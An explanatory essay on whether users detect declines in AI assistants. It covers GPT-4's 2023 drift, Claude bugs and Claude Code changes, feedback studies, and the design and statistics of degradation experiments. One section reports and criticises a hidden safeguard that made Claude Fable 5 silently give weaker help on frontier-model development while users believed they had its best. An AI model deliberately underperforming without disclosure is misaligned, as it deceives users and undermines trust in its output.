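In mid-2023, many enthusiasts believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, had been getting worse for a couple of months. OpenAI denied having made it worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. One was to work out step by step whether a number was prime. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

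| Task | GPT-4, March (% right) | GPT-4, June (% right) | GPT-3.5, March (% right) | GPT-3.5, June (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |

The June version of GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction to work step by step. Its answers to the prime-number questions shrank from an average of 638 characters to 4, and it labeled almost every number composite (not prime). Since half of the numbers were prime, it was right about half the time. The older GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks, and GPT-4 got better at questions that required combining several facts.

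These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. In a reply to that version, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called most of those prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. On this evidence, neither version could tell primes from composites, and the update changed which answer GPT-4 usually guessed.

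The reply distinguishes capability from behaviour. A chatbot gains its abilities in an expensive first stage of training that developers don't repeat, while cheaper fine-tuning affects whether it shows those abilities in response to a given prompt. Behaviour can therefore change a lot while capability stays the same. The reported decline in programming was partly a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a failure unless it ran exactly as the model wrote it, and the June version tended to add text around its code.

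The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found a large drop. Its result probably differs from AI as Normal Technology's because the two tests used different kinds of composites. AI as Normal Technology chose numbers with no prime factor below 30, such as 31 × 37 = 1,147. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 95 percent of composites in that range have a prime factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easier composites, while the June version got them right only because it called every number composite.

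It is still unclear whether the users who complained were right. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that they were noticing more of the model's flaws once the novelty had worn off. If so, their complaints were false alarms. But *AI as Normal Technology* points out that users develop prompts and routines that work for them, which a change in the model's behaviour can break. For these users the assistant has got worse, even if a different prompt would restore the old results.

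The prime-number test can't settle this, because few people use a chatbot to test for primes. The answers users got earlier would be better evidence, but most people don't keep them. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Willison thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. If each change had come with dated notes, outsiders could at least have checked whether complaints rose afterward.

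### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Began | What it did | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code | 2 September |
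| Faulty word selection | 25 August | Sometimes discarded the most likely next piece of text | 4 September |

The misrouting at first affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers that misrouted many more. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

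Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, 24 days after the first bug appeared. Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change, but it began deploying fixes four days later. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

Anthropic's automated evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", the company says in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result will miss a mistake the model later corrects, but a programmer watching it work may see the mistake and lose time to it.

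The timing suggests that users notice a fault more readily when it is common. Misrouting produced no recorded surge of complaints while it affected fewer than 1% of requests, and the surge came on the day it spread. But the other two bugs had started only four days earlier, so they may have caused some of the complaints. InfoQ also quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying the service had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Those problems gave users other reasons to be unhappy, which would have made it harder to spot a small rise in complaints about quality.

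Even after complaints surged, they were a poor guide to the cause. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different computing platforms, so reports seemed to contradict one another. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. The word-selection bug was even more erratic, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

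Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Perhaps some of these faults could have been found without users. InfoQ reports a Hacker News comment by Mike Hearn about an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

### Three changes to Claude Code

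Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the tool, which overlapped with different periods when users were complaining.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much Claude thinks before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high setting on 7 April.

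These complaints are weak evidence that people can detect a decline unaided, because Anthropic had explained the change in a message inside the program. Users who read it knew that Claude would now think less, which may have affected how they judged its answers. Anthropic had already measured the decline and considered it acceptable in exchange for speed, but the complaints showed that some users disagreed. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. They may have preferred the speed, failed to notice any decline, or never thought about the setting.

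The second change is better evidence. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also found that their usage allowance ran out faster, which Anthropic thinks was another effect of the bug.

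The faulty code had passed reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and one hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic's account mentions no announcement that could have prompted these complaints. But the change in reasoning effort had already led some users to think that Claude Code had declined, and they may have been looking for faults.

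A later check suggests that better automated review could have found the bug before users did. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 the faulty code and its surrounding context, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

The third change was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline, and introduced it on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, the company removed lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

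In this case users prompted the investigation, but a test identified the fault. A single user would have had little chance of noticing it. If the drop was three percentage points, the instruction caused about one extra failure in every 33 tasks. Users could see that the replies were shorter, but they could not tell from this that the code was worse. The effect on their work may have been larger or smaller than the effect on that test.

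Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic credits people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Those examples were valuable because engineers could rerun them, which they can't do with a complaint that Claude seems less clever.

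The company does not say how many of the complaints in those weeks were unrelated to any of the three changes. We therefore know that some complaints reflected real declines in quality, but not how many were false alarms.

### A safeguard that users could not see

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. In the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing the most advanced ("frontier") language models, and that users would not be able to see when this happened. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

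Fable 5 handled other restricted subjects openly. If someone asked for help with certain cybersecurity or biology work, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier model development, but Anthropic would weaken the help by altering the prompt or adjusting the model.

People learned about the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 by reading the system card, and there is no sign that anyone first noticed worse answers. Protests began within hours of the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). But this was a poor test of whether users could have noticed, because the safeguard lasted about two days and was meant to affect three requests in 10,000.

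Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this help and for hiding the restriction. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it is concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without equivalent safeguards, although it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard would also work against those most willing to break the terms.

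*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation for keeping the safeguard secret. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought a hidden one could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly while affecting very few legitimate requests. The original system card also said that Claude would "still respond helpfully", as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

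Wrongly flagging legitimate requests does hurt users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Fable 5 handed the question "What is protein?" over to the weaker model. When Anthropic agreed to make the hidden safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more such mistakes. But users who receive a notice can rephrase the question, complain, or use another assistant. If a hidden safeguard flags them by mistake, they get a worse answer and Anthropic is unlikely to hear about it.

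This is also the main reason to think an open refusal is more honest. When the assistant hides a reduction in quality, the user is likely to believe they have its best help, which they would know they didn't have after a refusal. They may build on a poor answer, or blame themselves when it fails, as some students did after using Bo and colleagues' agreeing chatbot. According to Goldman, the critics' basic expectation is that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't.

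Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". He worried that a developer who accepted this might later let a model silently manipulate a workplace that it judged unsafe, though he did not accuse Anthropic of doing so. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible safeguard, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Other critics feared that academics could not measure the model properly because they would not know which results reflected its real ability.

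Some people objected to the restriction itself, whether hidden or not. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the way to slow AI development was for the leading company to stop using its own best model for such work (Fortune, 2026). Zvi, in contrast, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for limiting this help to itself but made a serious mistake by hiding the limit.

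The hidden safeguard was also in tension with the company's published standards for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), issued in January, says that Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It also says that Claude should never deceive users in ways they would object to, and that Claude should say when it is holding back on a task, though not necessarily why, instead of passing off weaker work as its best.

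The safeguard may not have strictly contradicted the constitution. The constitution describes how the model should behave, and its defaults on what to tell users appear in a passage about businesses that build products on Claude. Anthropic applied the safeguard to the model, which may not have known that its help was weaker. But users were in the same position either way, and the stated reason for telling them, that they could seek help elsewhere, applied equally.

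Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Requests that triggered it would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. Software connected directly to the model would receive a reason for the refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. According to the revised system card, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, preferred the visible approach when Anthropic interviewed it about both, though it still expressed some concerns.

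Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the damage to trust. In its April account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Two months later it did intentionally degrade them, for a narrow set of requests and with a general announcement. A policy like this makes complaints harder to interpret, because a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether a bug or a safeguard caused it. It also gives the developer a reason to disregard some accurate complaints, since users who report worse help with building models would be describing an intended effect.

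### Why users who notice may not report

The Claude bugs became known because some users took the trouble to describe them. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why most people don't, interviewing 16 people about what they did when a conversation with an assistant went wrong. Eleven regularly used assistants for complex work such as research and coding, and five mostly for simpler purposes such as general factual questions.

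Participants had noticed many problems. Ten said that assistants lost track of the context or the original goal, and others mentioned invented sources or an assistant that agreed with them when they were wrong. They usually repeated or reworded the request. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another assistant or did the work themselves. One participant stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Some less experienced participants had not known that they could give feedback.

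Sharma and colleagues identify four barriers to giving useful feedback:

- **Common ground:** the assistant drifts away from the task, and the user leaves instead of correcting it.
- **Verifiability:** checking the answer takes too much effort, so the user skips it. One participant said they looked at the overall structure and relied on "a gut check".
- **Communication:** the user knows that something is wrong but can't explain what.
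- **Informativeness:** the user says too little to be useful, such as "try again".

Difficulty verifying an answer can stop people from noticing a fault. The other three barriers affect people who have already noticed one. Rewording a request may also solve the user's immediate problem, while a report to the developer mostly benefits other people later, so it is reasonable for a busy user to reword the request and move on.

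The study mainly covers feedback that people give the assistant during a conversation, which is uncommon. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89 percent contained any feedback, including remarks as brief as "wrong". Many of the other conversations may have gone well, so the figure doesn't measure how often users let faults pass without comment. Reports to the developer are probably rarer still, because they take an extra step.

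When users complain only to the assistant, engineers may never see the complaints. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, which made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce. Tools that summarise conversations in bulk can recover some of this information. In tests before Fable 5's release, Anthropic used one called Clio to look for emotion in the model's side of conversations. Anthropic found negative emotion in 2.1 percent of conversations in the Claude app. Users' criticism of failed answers caused 28.8 percent of those cases, or about 0.6 percent of all the conversations. This method misses criticism to which the model responded neutrally, and it can't count users who left without complaining.

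Better interfaces can help people express what they have noticed. Sharma and colleagues built one that let users attach comments to particular passages and helped them turn vague reactions into specific requests. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another, and they gave better feedback, more often, with the new interface. Because the tasks drew on their own experiences, the participants were well placed to say what was wrong. The interface would help less if users couldn't tell that an answer was false.

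### Which faults users caught

Users were best at noticing faults that kept recurring. Complaints about Claude surged when misrouting became common, and the fault often persisted for the rest of a conversation. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning also affected every later turn of a session. If an assistant forgets the plan once, a user may blame chance or an unclear prompt, but if it happens five times, the assistant is the more likely cause.

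People could also recognise many of these faults without knowing the right answer. Nobody needs expertise to see that Chinese characters don't belong in an English reply, that an assistant is repeating work it has just done, or that GPT-4o's praise was absurd.

Many of the users were also programmers. They can run the code, keep earlier versions and post an example that shows the problem, so they get much more feedback on whether the assistant is right than most people do. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study had no such check and could not estimate how accurate their chatbot had been. The fact that Claude Code's users noticed a decline is therefore weak evidence that people asking for medical or legal advice would notice one.

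Users often found problems before Anthropic's tests did, but this does not mean they prevented much harm. The misrouting lasted 30 days before its first fix, and the reasoning bug lasted 15. In both cases, users were already complaining for part of that time while engineers tried to work out whether there was a fault and where it was.

These cases also make users look better at noticing faults than they are, because developers can only write about faults that somebody has found. If Claude had instead given slightly worse advice about home canning during the same weeks, users would have had no syntax errors or forgotten plans to report, and Anthropic might never have had a reason to investigate.

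## How can one test whether users would notice, and how much should their reports count?

Accounts of past faults rarely show how many users received worse answers without noticing, or how many complained about an assistant that had not changed. Researchers can measure both if they create the fault themselves, because they then know which users received the worse answers.

### Designing the experiment

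Suppose a team wants to know whether people would notice if an assistant's advice about household finances got worse. A sound experiment could have six steps.

1. The researchers write two answers to each question, one sound and one flawed, with the same length, layout and tone.
2. Every participant starts with the sound assistant. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half of them switch to the flawed one without knowing it.
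3. For each question, the participant gives their own answer, reads the advice, and then gives a final answer.
4. Someone who does not know which assistant the participant had scores the final answers.
5. The participant rates the assistant, estimates their own score, and then answers questions about whether anything changed.
6. The researchers explain the experiment and correct every wrong answer.

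The two sets of answers have to match so that people can't react to a difference in style. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a similar design, in which students received four sound and four flawed AI suggestions on corresponding aspects of their proposals. Matching makes the test strict, because real faults often change an assistant's style as well as its accuracy. The team would need to repeat the experiment with other flaws, such as omissions or agreement with the user's mistakes, before generalising.

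The participants who keep the sound assistant serve as a control group, showing how many people report a decline when the assistant has not changed. This comparison works only if participants do not know that there are two versions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each clinician one type of AI advice and did not mention the others. Each clinician also decided one randomly chosen case without AI, so that the researchers could measure unaided performance.

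Switching people halfway matters because someone who has only ever used the flawed assistant can't notice a decline.

### Ratings, suspicions and self-assessments

Some users may have noticed the flaw even if both groups give the assistant the same average rating. Suppose a fifth of users notice it and rate the assistant two points lower, while the rest prefer the flawed answers and rate it half a point higher. The average stays the same, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5. Others may notice a problem but blame their own question or give a polite rating anyway. In a small experiment, chance can also hide a real difference.

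How many people seem to notice depends on how researchers measure noticing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers in each of 20 trials. In four of these trials, Wu used the next page to present the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and ask them to explain why. People objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps.

Eleven of the 50 objected at least once. Another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. So 22 percent noticed if one counts only objections, and 40 percent if one includes the questionnaire. Some of the nine may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, while others may have worked it out only when asked. Noticing a swapped answer is a different task from noticing a false one, so these percentages do not carry over to bad advice.

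Asking people directly whether the assistant got worse suggests that it might have. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played several games with AI advisers. After each game, the researchers asked whether an adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion with high confidence. Anyone who answered this after the first game had a reason to watch for such suggestions in the second.

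*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) instead asks participants at the end what they think the study was about, to find out who guessed its purpose. It also cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results, which is some evidence that people don't simply behave as they think researchers want. But asking directly about quality can also make people reinterpret an ordinary mistake as a sign of decline.

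The team should begin with an open question, such as "Did anything about the assistant surprise you?", and end by asking whether the advice got worse. Participants should not be able to go back and change earlier answers, and both groups should get the same questions. Participants should estimate their own scores before anyone mentions a fault, because suggesting that the advice was bad could lower their estimates. Comparing these estimates with their suspicions helps distinguish people who blame the assistant from those who blame themselves.

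### Consent and debriefing

Telling participants about the flaw in advance would spoil the experiment, but the consent form can still say that the assistant may make mistakes and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. Both groups should read the same form, because warning only one group would affect how suspicious its members were.

Wu obtained consent beforehand, explained the swaps in writing afterwards, and let participants withdraw their data, which nobody did. In an experiment with bad advice, the explanation should also include the right answers. Even this may not undo the harm, since telling people about a biased writing assistant did not reverse its influence in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should choose questions on which a lingering mistake would do little damage, and participants should not carry out the advice, for example by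 canning beans.

Testing real users is harder to justify because they have not volunteered and may act on bad advice before anyone can correct it. A developer can instead use paid volunteers, or randomly choose which users first receive an update it expects to be an improvement.

### Separating detection from readiness to complain

Suppose 35 percent of people whose assistant got worse report a decline, and so do 25 percent of people whose assistant stayed the same. The first figure alone would suggest that about a third of people noticed when their assistant got worse, but most of those people might have reported a decline anyway.

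Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first used to study perception, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. In this example, z(0.35) is −0.385 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d′ is about 0.29. A d′ of zero means people can't tell the difference at all. People in their twenties had a d′ of about 2.4 at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

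People who complain more readily have more hits and more false alarms. A group with 60 percent hits and about 49 percent false alarms would also have a d′ of 0.29. The theory measures this readiness separately, with the criterion c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first group's criterion is 0.53 and the second's is about −0.11. A positive value means that people are reluctant to report a problem.

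Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to report faults rather than worse at seeing them. A fall in complaints about an assistant might likewise mean that users have become less willing to complain. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that d′, a measure of how well people detect faults, is independent of this reluctance only if people's impressions follow bell curves of equal width with and without the fault. Researchers can check this by asking people to rate how sure they are that something changed.

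Measuring d′ and criterion separately also helps in judging whether training works. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, while their criterion did not change significantly. The criterion result matters because the training used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might just have taught analysts to call more images fake. A warning about AI mistakes would also need to raise users' d′, rather than just make them call more answers wrong.

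### When most sessions are fine

A d′ of 0.29 is too low for a developer to trust individual reports. Suppose 1 percent of sessions are degraded and users have the same hit and false-alarm rates as before. Out of 10,000 sessions, the 100 degraded ones produce 35 correct reports, and the other 9,900 produce 2,475 false ones. Only 35 of the 2,510 reports, or about 1.4 percent, are correct.

Even if individual users are poor at noticing worse guidance, their pooled answers can be quite informative. With about 330 people in each group, an experiment would have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 35 percent report rate from a 25 percent one. This figure and those below assume a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent threshold.

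The approximate number of ratings needed per group is

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the approval rates before and after the change. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the difference, so a change half as large takes about four times as many ratings to detect. The table shows this for an assistant whose approval rate is normally 80 percent.

| Effect of the fault | Overall approval afterwards (%) | Ratings needed per group |
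|---|---|---|
| Cuts approval by 20 points in all traffic | 60 | About 80 |
| Cuts approval by 1 point in all traffic | 79 | About 25,600 |
| Cuts approval by 20 points in 1 percent of traffic | 79.8 | About 630,000 |
| Cuts approval by 20 points in 0.03 percent of traffic | 79.994 | About 700 million |
| Has no perceptible effect | 80 | No number is enough |

These are numbers of ratings, not answers. If users rate one answer in 1,000, a developer needs about 26 million answers per group to collect 25,600 ratings. The developer needs even more if a few users supply many of the ratings, because one person's ratings tend to be similar.

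The 0.03 percent row matches the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect. Ordinary ratings could hardly reveal a fault this rare. But a developer that can identify the affected requests and compare them with similar unaffected ones needs only about 80 ratings per group. This is feasible for a deliberate safeguard, because the developer can log each activation and randomly exempt some requests. With an unknown bug, the developer does not know which requests are affected.

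Running an experiment longer doesn't always help either. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) found that longer experiments at Microsoft did not give more precise results for some measures, including how many times each user visited Bing. The variation between users grew along with the data, so the company had to include more users from the start.

### Measuring the damage

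Experiments can also measure how much a fault harms people's work, whether or not they notice it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a Resilience Stress Test for this purpose. It divides a person's performance at time t after the fault begins, q(t), by their performance beforehand, q₀:

p(t) = q(t) / q₀

A value of 0.6 means that the person still achieves 60 percent of what they did before. The deepest loss is

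D = 1 − lowest value of p(t)

The average loss, L, is the mean of 1 − p(t) over the whole period after the change, counting any improvement on the baseline as a loss of zero. The overall score is FR = 1 − L, so a long decline lowers it more than a brief one of the same depth.

Liu applied these formulas to chess data from *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* by Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023). In their experiment, 100 people each solved 30 chess problems with an AI's help. For half of the people, the AI suggested a good move on 80 percent of the first 20 problems and on only 20 percent of the last ten. Every bad suggestion was a move that put the player at a disadvantage.

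| Problems | Good final moves (%) | p(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20, before the change | 69.6 | 1.00 |
| 21–25 | 20.8 | 0.30 |
| 26–30 | 32.8 | 0.47 |

The largest loss was therefore 0.70, and FR was (0.30 + 0.47) / 2 = 0.385. People adapted somewhat in the last five problems, but of the 48 whose baseline was high enough for the calculation, only 4 returned to 90 percent of that baseline. The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not get correspondingly worse, so harder problems don't explain the decline.

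The baseline included a good assistant's help, so the score combines the loss of that help with any harm from following bad suggestions. A player who ignored the AI completely after the change could still show a large loss.

These players got more feedback than most users of an assistant do. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, the AI's quality changed "without notice", but after each problem players learned whether their final move had been good. They then rated how good they and the AI were at choosing moves. They did not learn whether a suggestion they rejected would have worked, so they had full feedback on the AI only when they followed it.

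Yet the players had trouble working out what had gone wrong. The original analysis, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found that people often blamed themselves and kept relying on an AI that was performing poorly. Whether people accepted a suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI. A bad assistant can therefore make people rely on it more by lowering their confidence in their own judgment.

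Liu also tested whether better self-assessment protects people, using data from *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). In that experiment, 249 people solved two batches of logical-reasoning problems with AI advice, and some took a tutorial between batches showing that the advice could be wrong. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their performance on the first batch, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14 on the second. Some of this drop may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually large errors tend to have smaller ones the next time.

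The tutorial had no detectable effect on how often people reached the right answer when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 6.0. An earlier study by He and colleagues reported that the tutorial helped people who overestimated themselves to rely on the AI more appropriately, but could make people who underestimated themselves rely on it less appropriately. These effects could cancel out, although Liu found only weak evidence that the two groups' performance changed differently. Users who know how well they are doing still need some other way to tell which piece of advice is wrong.

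Liu's other datasets show why researchers need to record people's answers before showing them the advice. In a trip-planning experiment, final accuracy ranged from 21 to 72 percent across conditions, but most of this variation was already present in people's initial answers. A stress test also has to include good advice, because otherwise people who ignore the assistant altogether would look resilient. When people judged art, those who did best with misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right.

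Liu developed the method while examining these datasets, so it still needs testing on new ones. A drop from 80 to 20 percent accuracy is also much larger than the subtle declines that users may fail to notice.

### Other ways to find faults

Developers need not rely on users to find faults. Each of the main alternatives misses some problems too.

| Check | What it involves | What it catches | What it misses |
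|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Collecting ratings and complaints | Visible or recurring problems, including ones nobody thought to test | Errors users can't recognise, and users who leave silently |
| Known-answer audit | Asking the live assistant questions with established answers | Plausible errors, whatever their tone | Subjects outside the audit, and questions without settled answers |
| Expert review | Having specialists assess a sample of answers | Omissions and poor judgment | Rare faults, and mistakes the experts share |
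| Outcome follow-up | Finding out later how people fared | Harm that nobody recognised at the time | Harm too rare or delayed to measure, or with too many other causes |
| Regression test | Running the same tasks on old and new versions before release | Lost abilities that the tests cover | Untested tasks, and faults that arise only in the live system |

When users miss most errors, testing an assistant on questions with known answers can detect a drop in accuracy with far less data than user ratings require. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent, but users notice only one error in five and withhold approval when they do. Approval would fall from 80 to 79 percent, and detecting that change would take about 25,600 ratings per version. Detecting the drop in accuracy directly would take about 430 test questions per version.

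Audits can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.03 percent of requests, auditors need to test about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request. User complaints may suggest where the fault lies, so that auditors can concentrate on those requests.

Expert reviewers can be misled too. Liu's data include 223 people working in dermatology, with an average of 15.5 years' experience. On cases where the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51 percent before they saw its advice to 44 percent afterwards. Reviewers should therefore write down their own answer before reading the assistant's, and should not know which version of the assistant they are reviewing.

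Tracking users' outcomes works best when the developer has randomly assigned people to versions. Otherwise, a difference in people's finances may reflect who used each version or what was happening in the economy. Even with random assignment, a follow-up of home canners might find no botulism in either group because most badly canned jars contain no toxin.

Regression tests can stop a fault before it reaches anyone, but only if they include tasks that expose it. After its tests missed a harmful change to Claude Code's instructions, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on every such change. It also said it would gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence and have more of its staff use the exact public version.

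These checks can be combined. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists learned to examine every X-ray with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. User reports can serve as the first stage. Suppose experts review the 2,510 reports from the earlier example and confirm 90 percent of the real faults and 5 percent of the false alarms. They will confirm about 155 reports, of which about 20 percent are correct, compared with 1.4 percent of the original reports. This review will miss the 65 degraded sessions that nobody reported, so someone also has to check sessions without complaints.

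### Inferences from ratings and complaints

Suppose an A/B test collects 25,600 ratings of each version, and users approve of 80 percent of the answers from each. The developer can be fairly confident that the update has not reduced approval by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that most users like the new version about as much as the old one, and that it has no common fault that annoys them.

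Steady ratings after an update are weak evidence that the advice is still as good. If users notice one error in five, accuracy could still have fallen by 3.5 points, or by more if the update also made the assistant more pleasant. To infer accuracy from ratings, a developer must know how often users notice errors on that subject, which requires an experiment or an audit. Good ratings from programmers who run the code count for more than good ratings from people asking about food preservation, because the programmers are more likely to notice errors.

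Heavy use is even easier to misread. Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in a Bing experiment gave people very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Longer conversations with an assistant may likewise mean that people enjoy it or that they can't get a usable answer. Kohavi and colleagues preferred to measure how often users came back, since satisfied users should return more, but users will also return to an assistant whose mistakes they never discover.

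A rise in complaints justifies an investigation but does not establish that the assistant has got worse. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that complaints surge after 60 percent of faulty updates and 10 percent of sound ones. After a surge, the probability of a fault rises from 10 to 40 percent. Without a surge, it falls only to about 5 percent. If users can't perceive the fault, a lack of complaints leaves the probability at 10 percent.

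A surge in complaints is stronger evidence against an update if the developer has released it to a random half of users and only that half complains more. News coverage or a general change of mood should affect both halves. Developers can also run what Kohavi and colleagues call an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, to see how much complaints vary when nothing has changed. Earlier problems can still affect how users behave, however. Three months after one Bing bug, the affected users' behaviour had not fully recovered, so a developer should assign users to new groups before the next comparison.

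One specific complaint can be enough to prompt an investigation. If a user reports that the assistant recommended boiling-water canning for green beans, someone can check the recipe against a tested guide and ask the assistant the same question several times. The developer would have to use its own records and tests to find out whether the error is new and how many other people received it.
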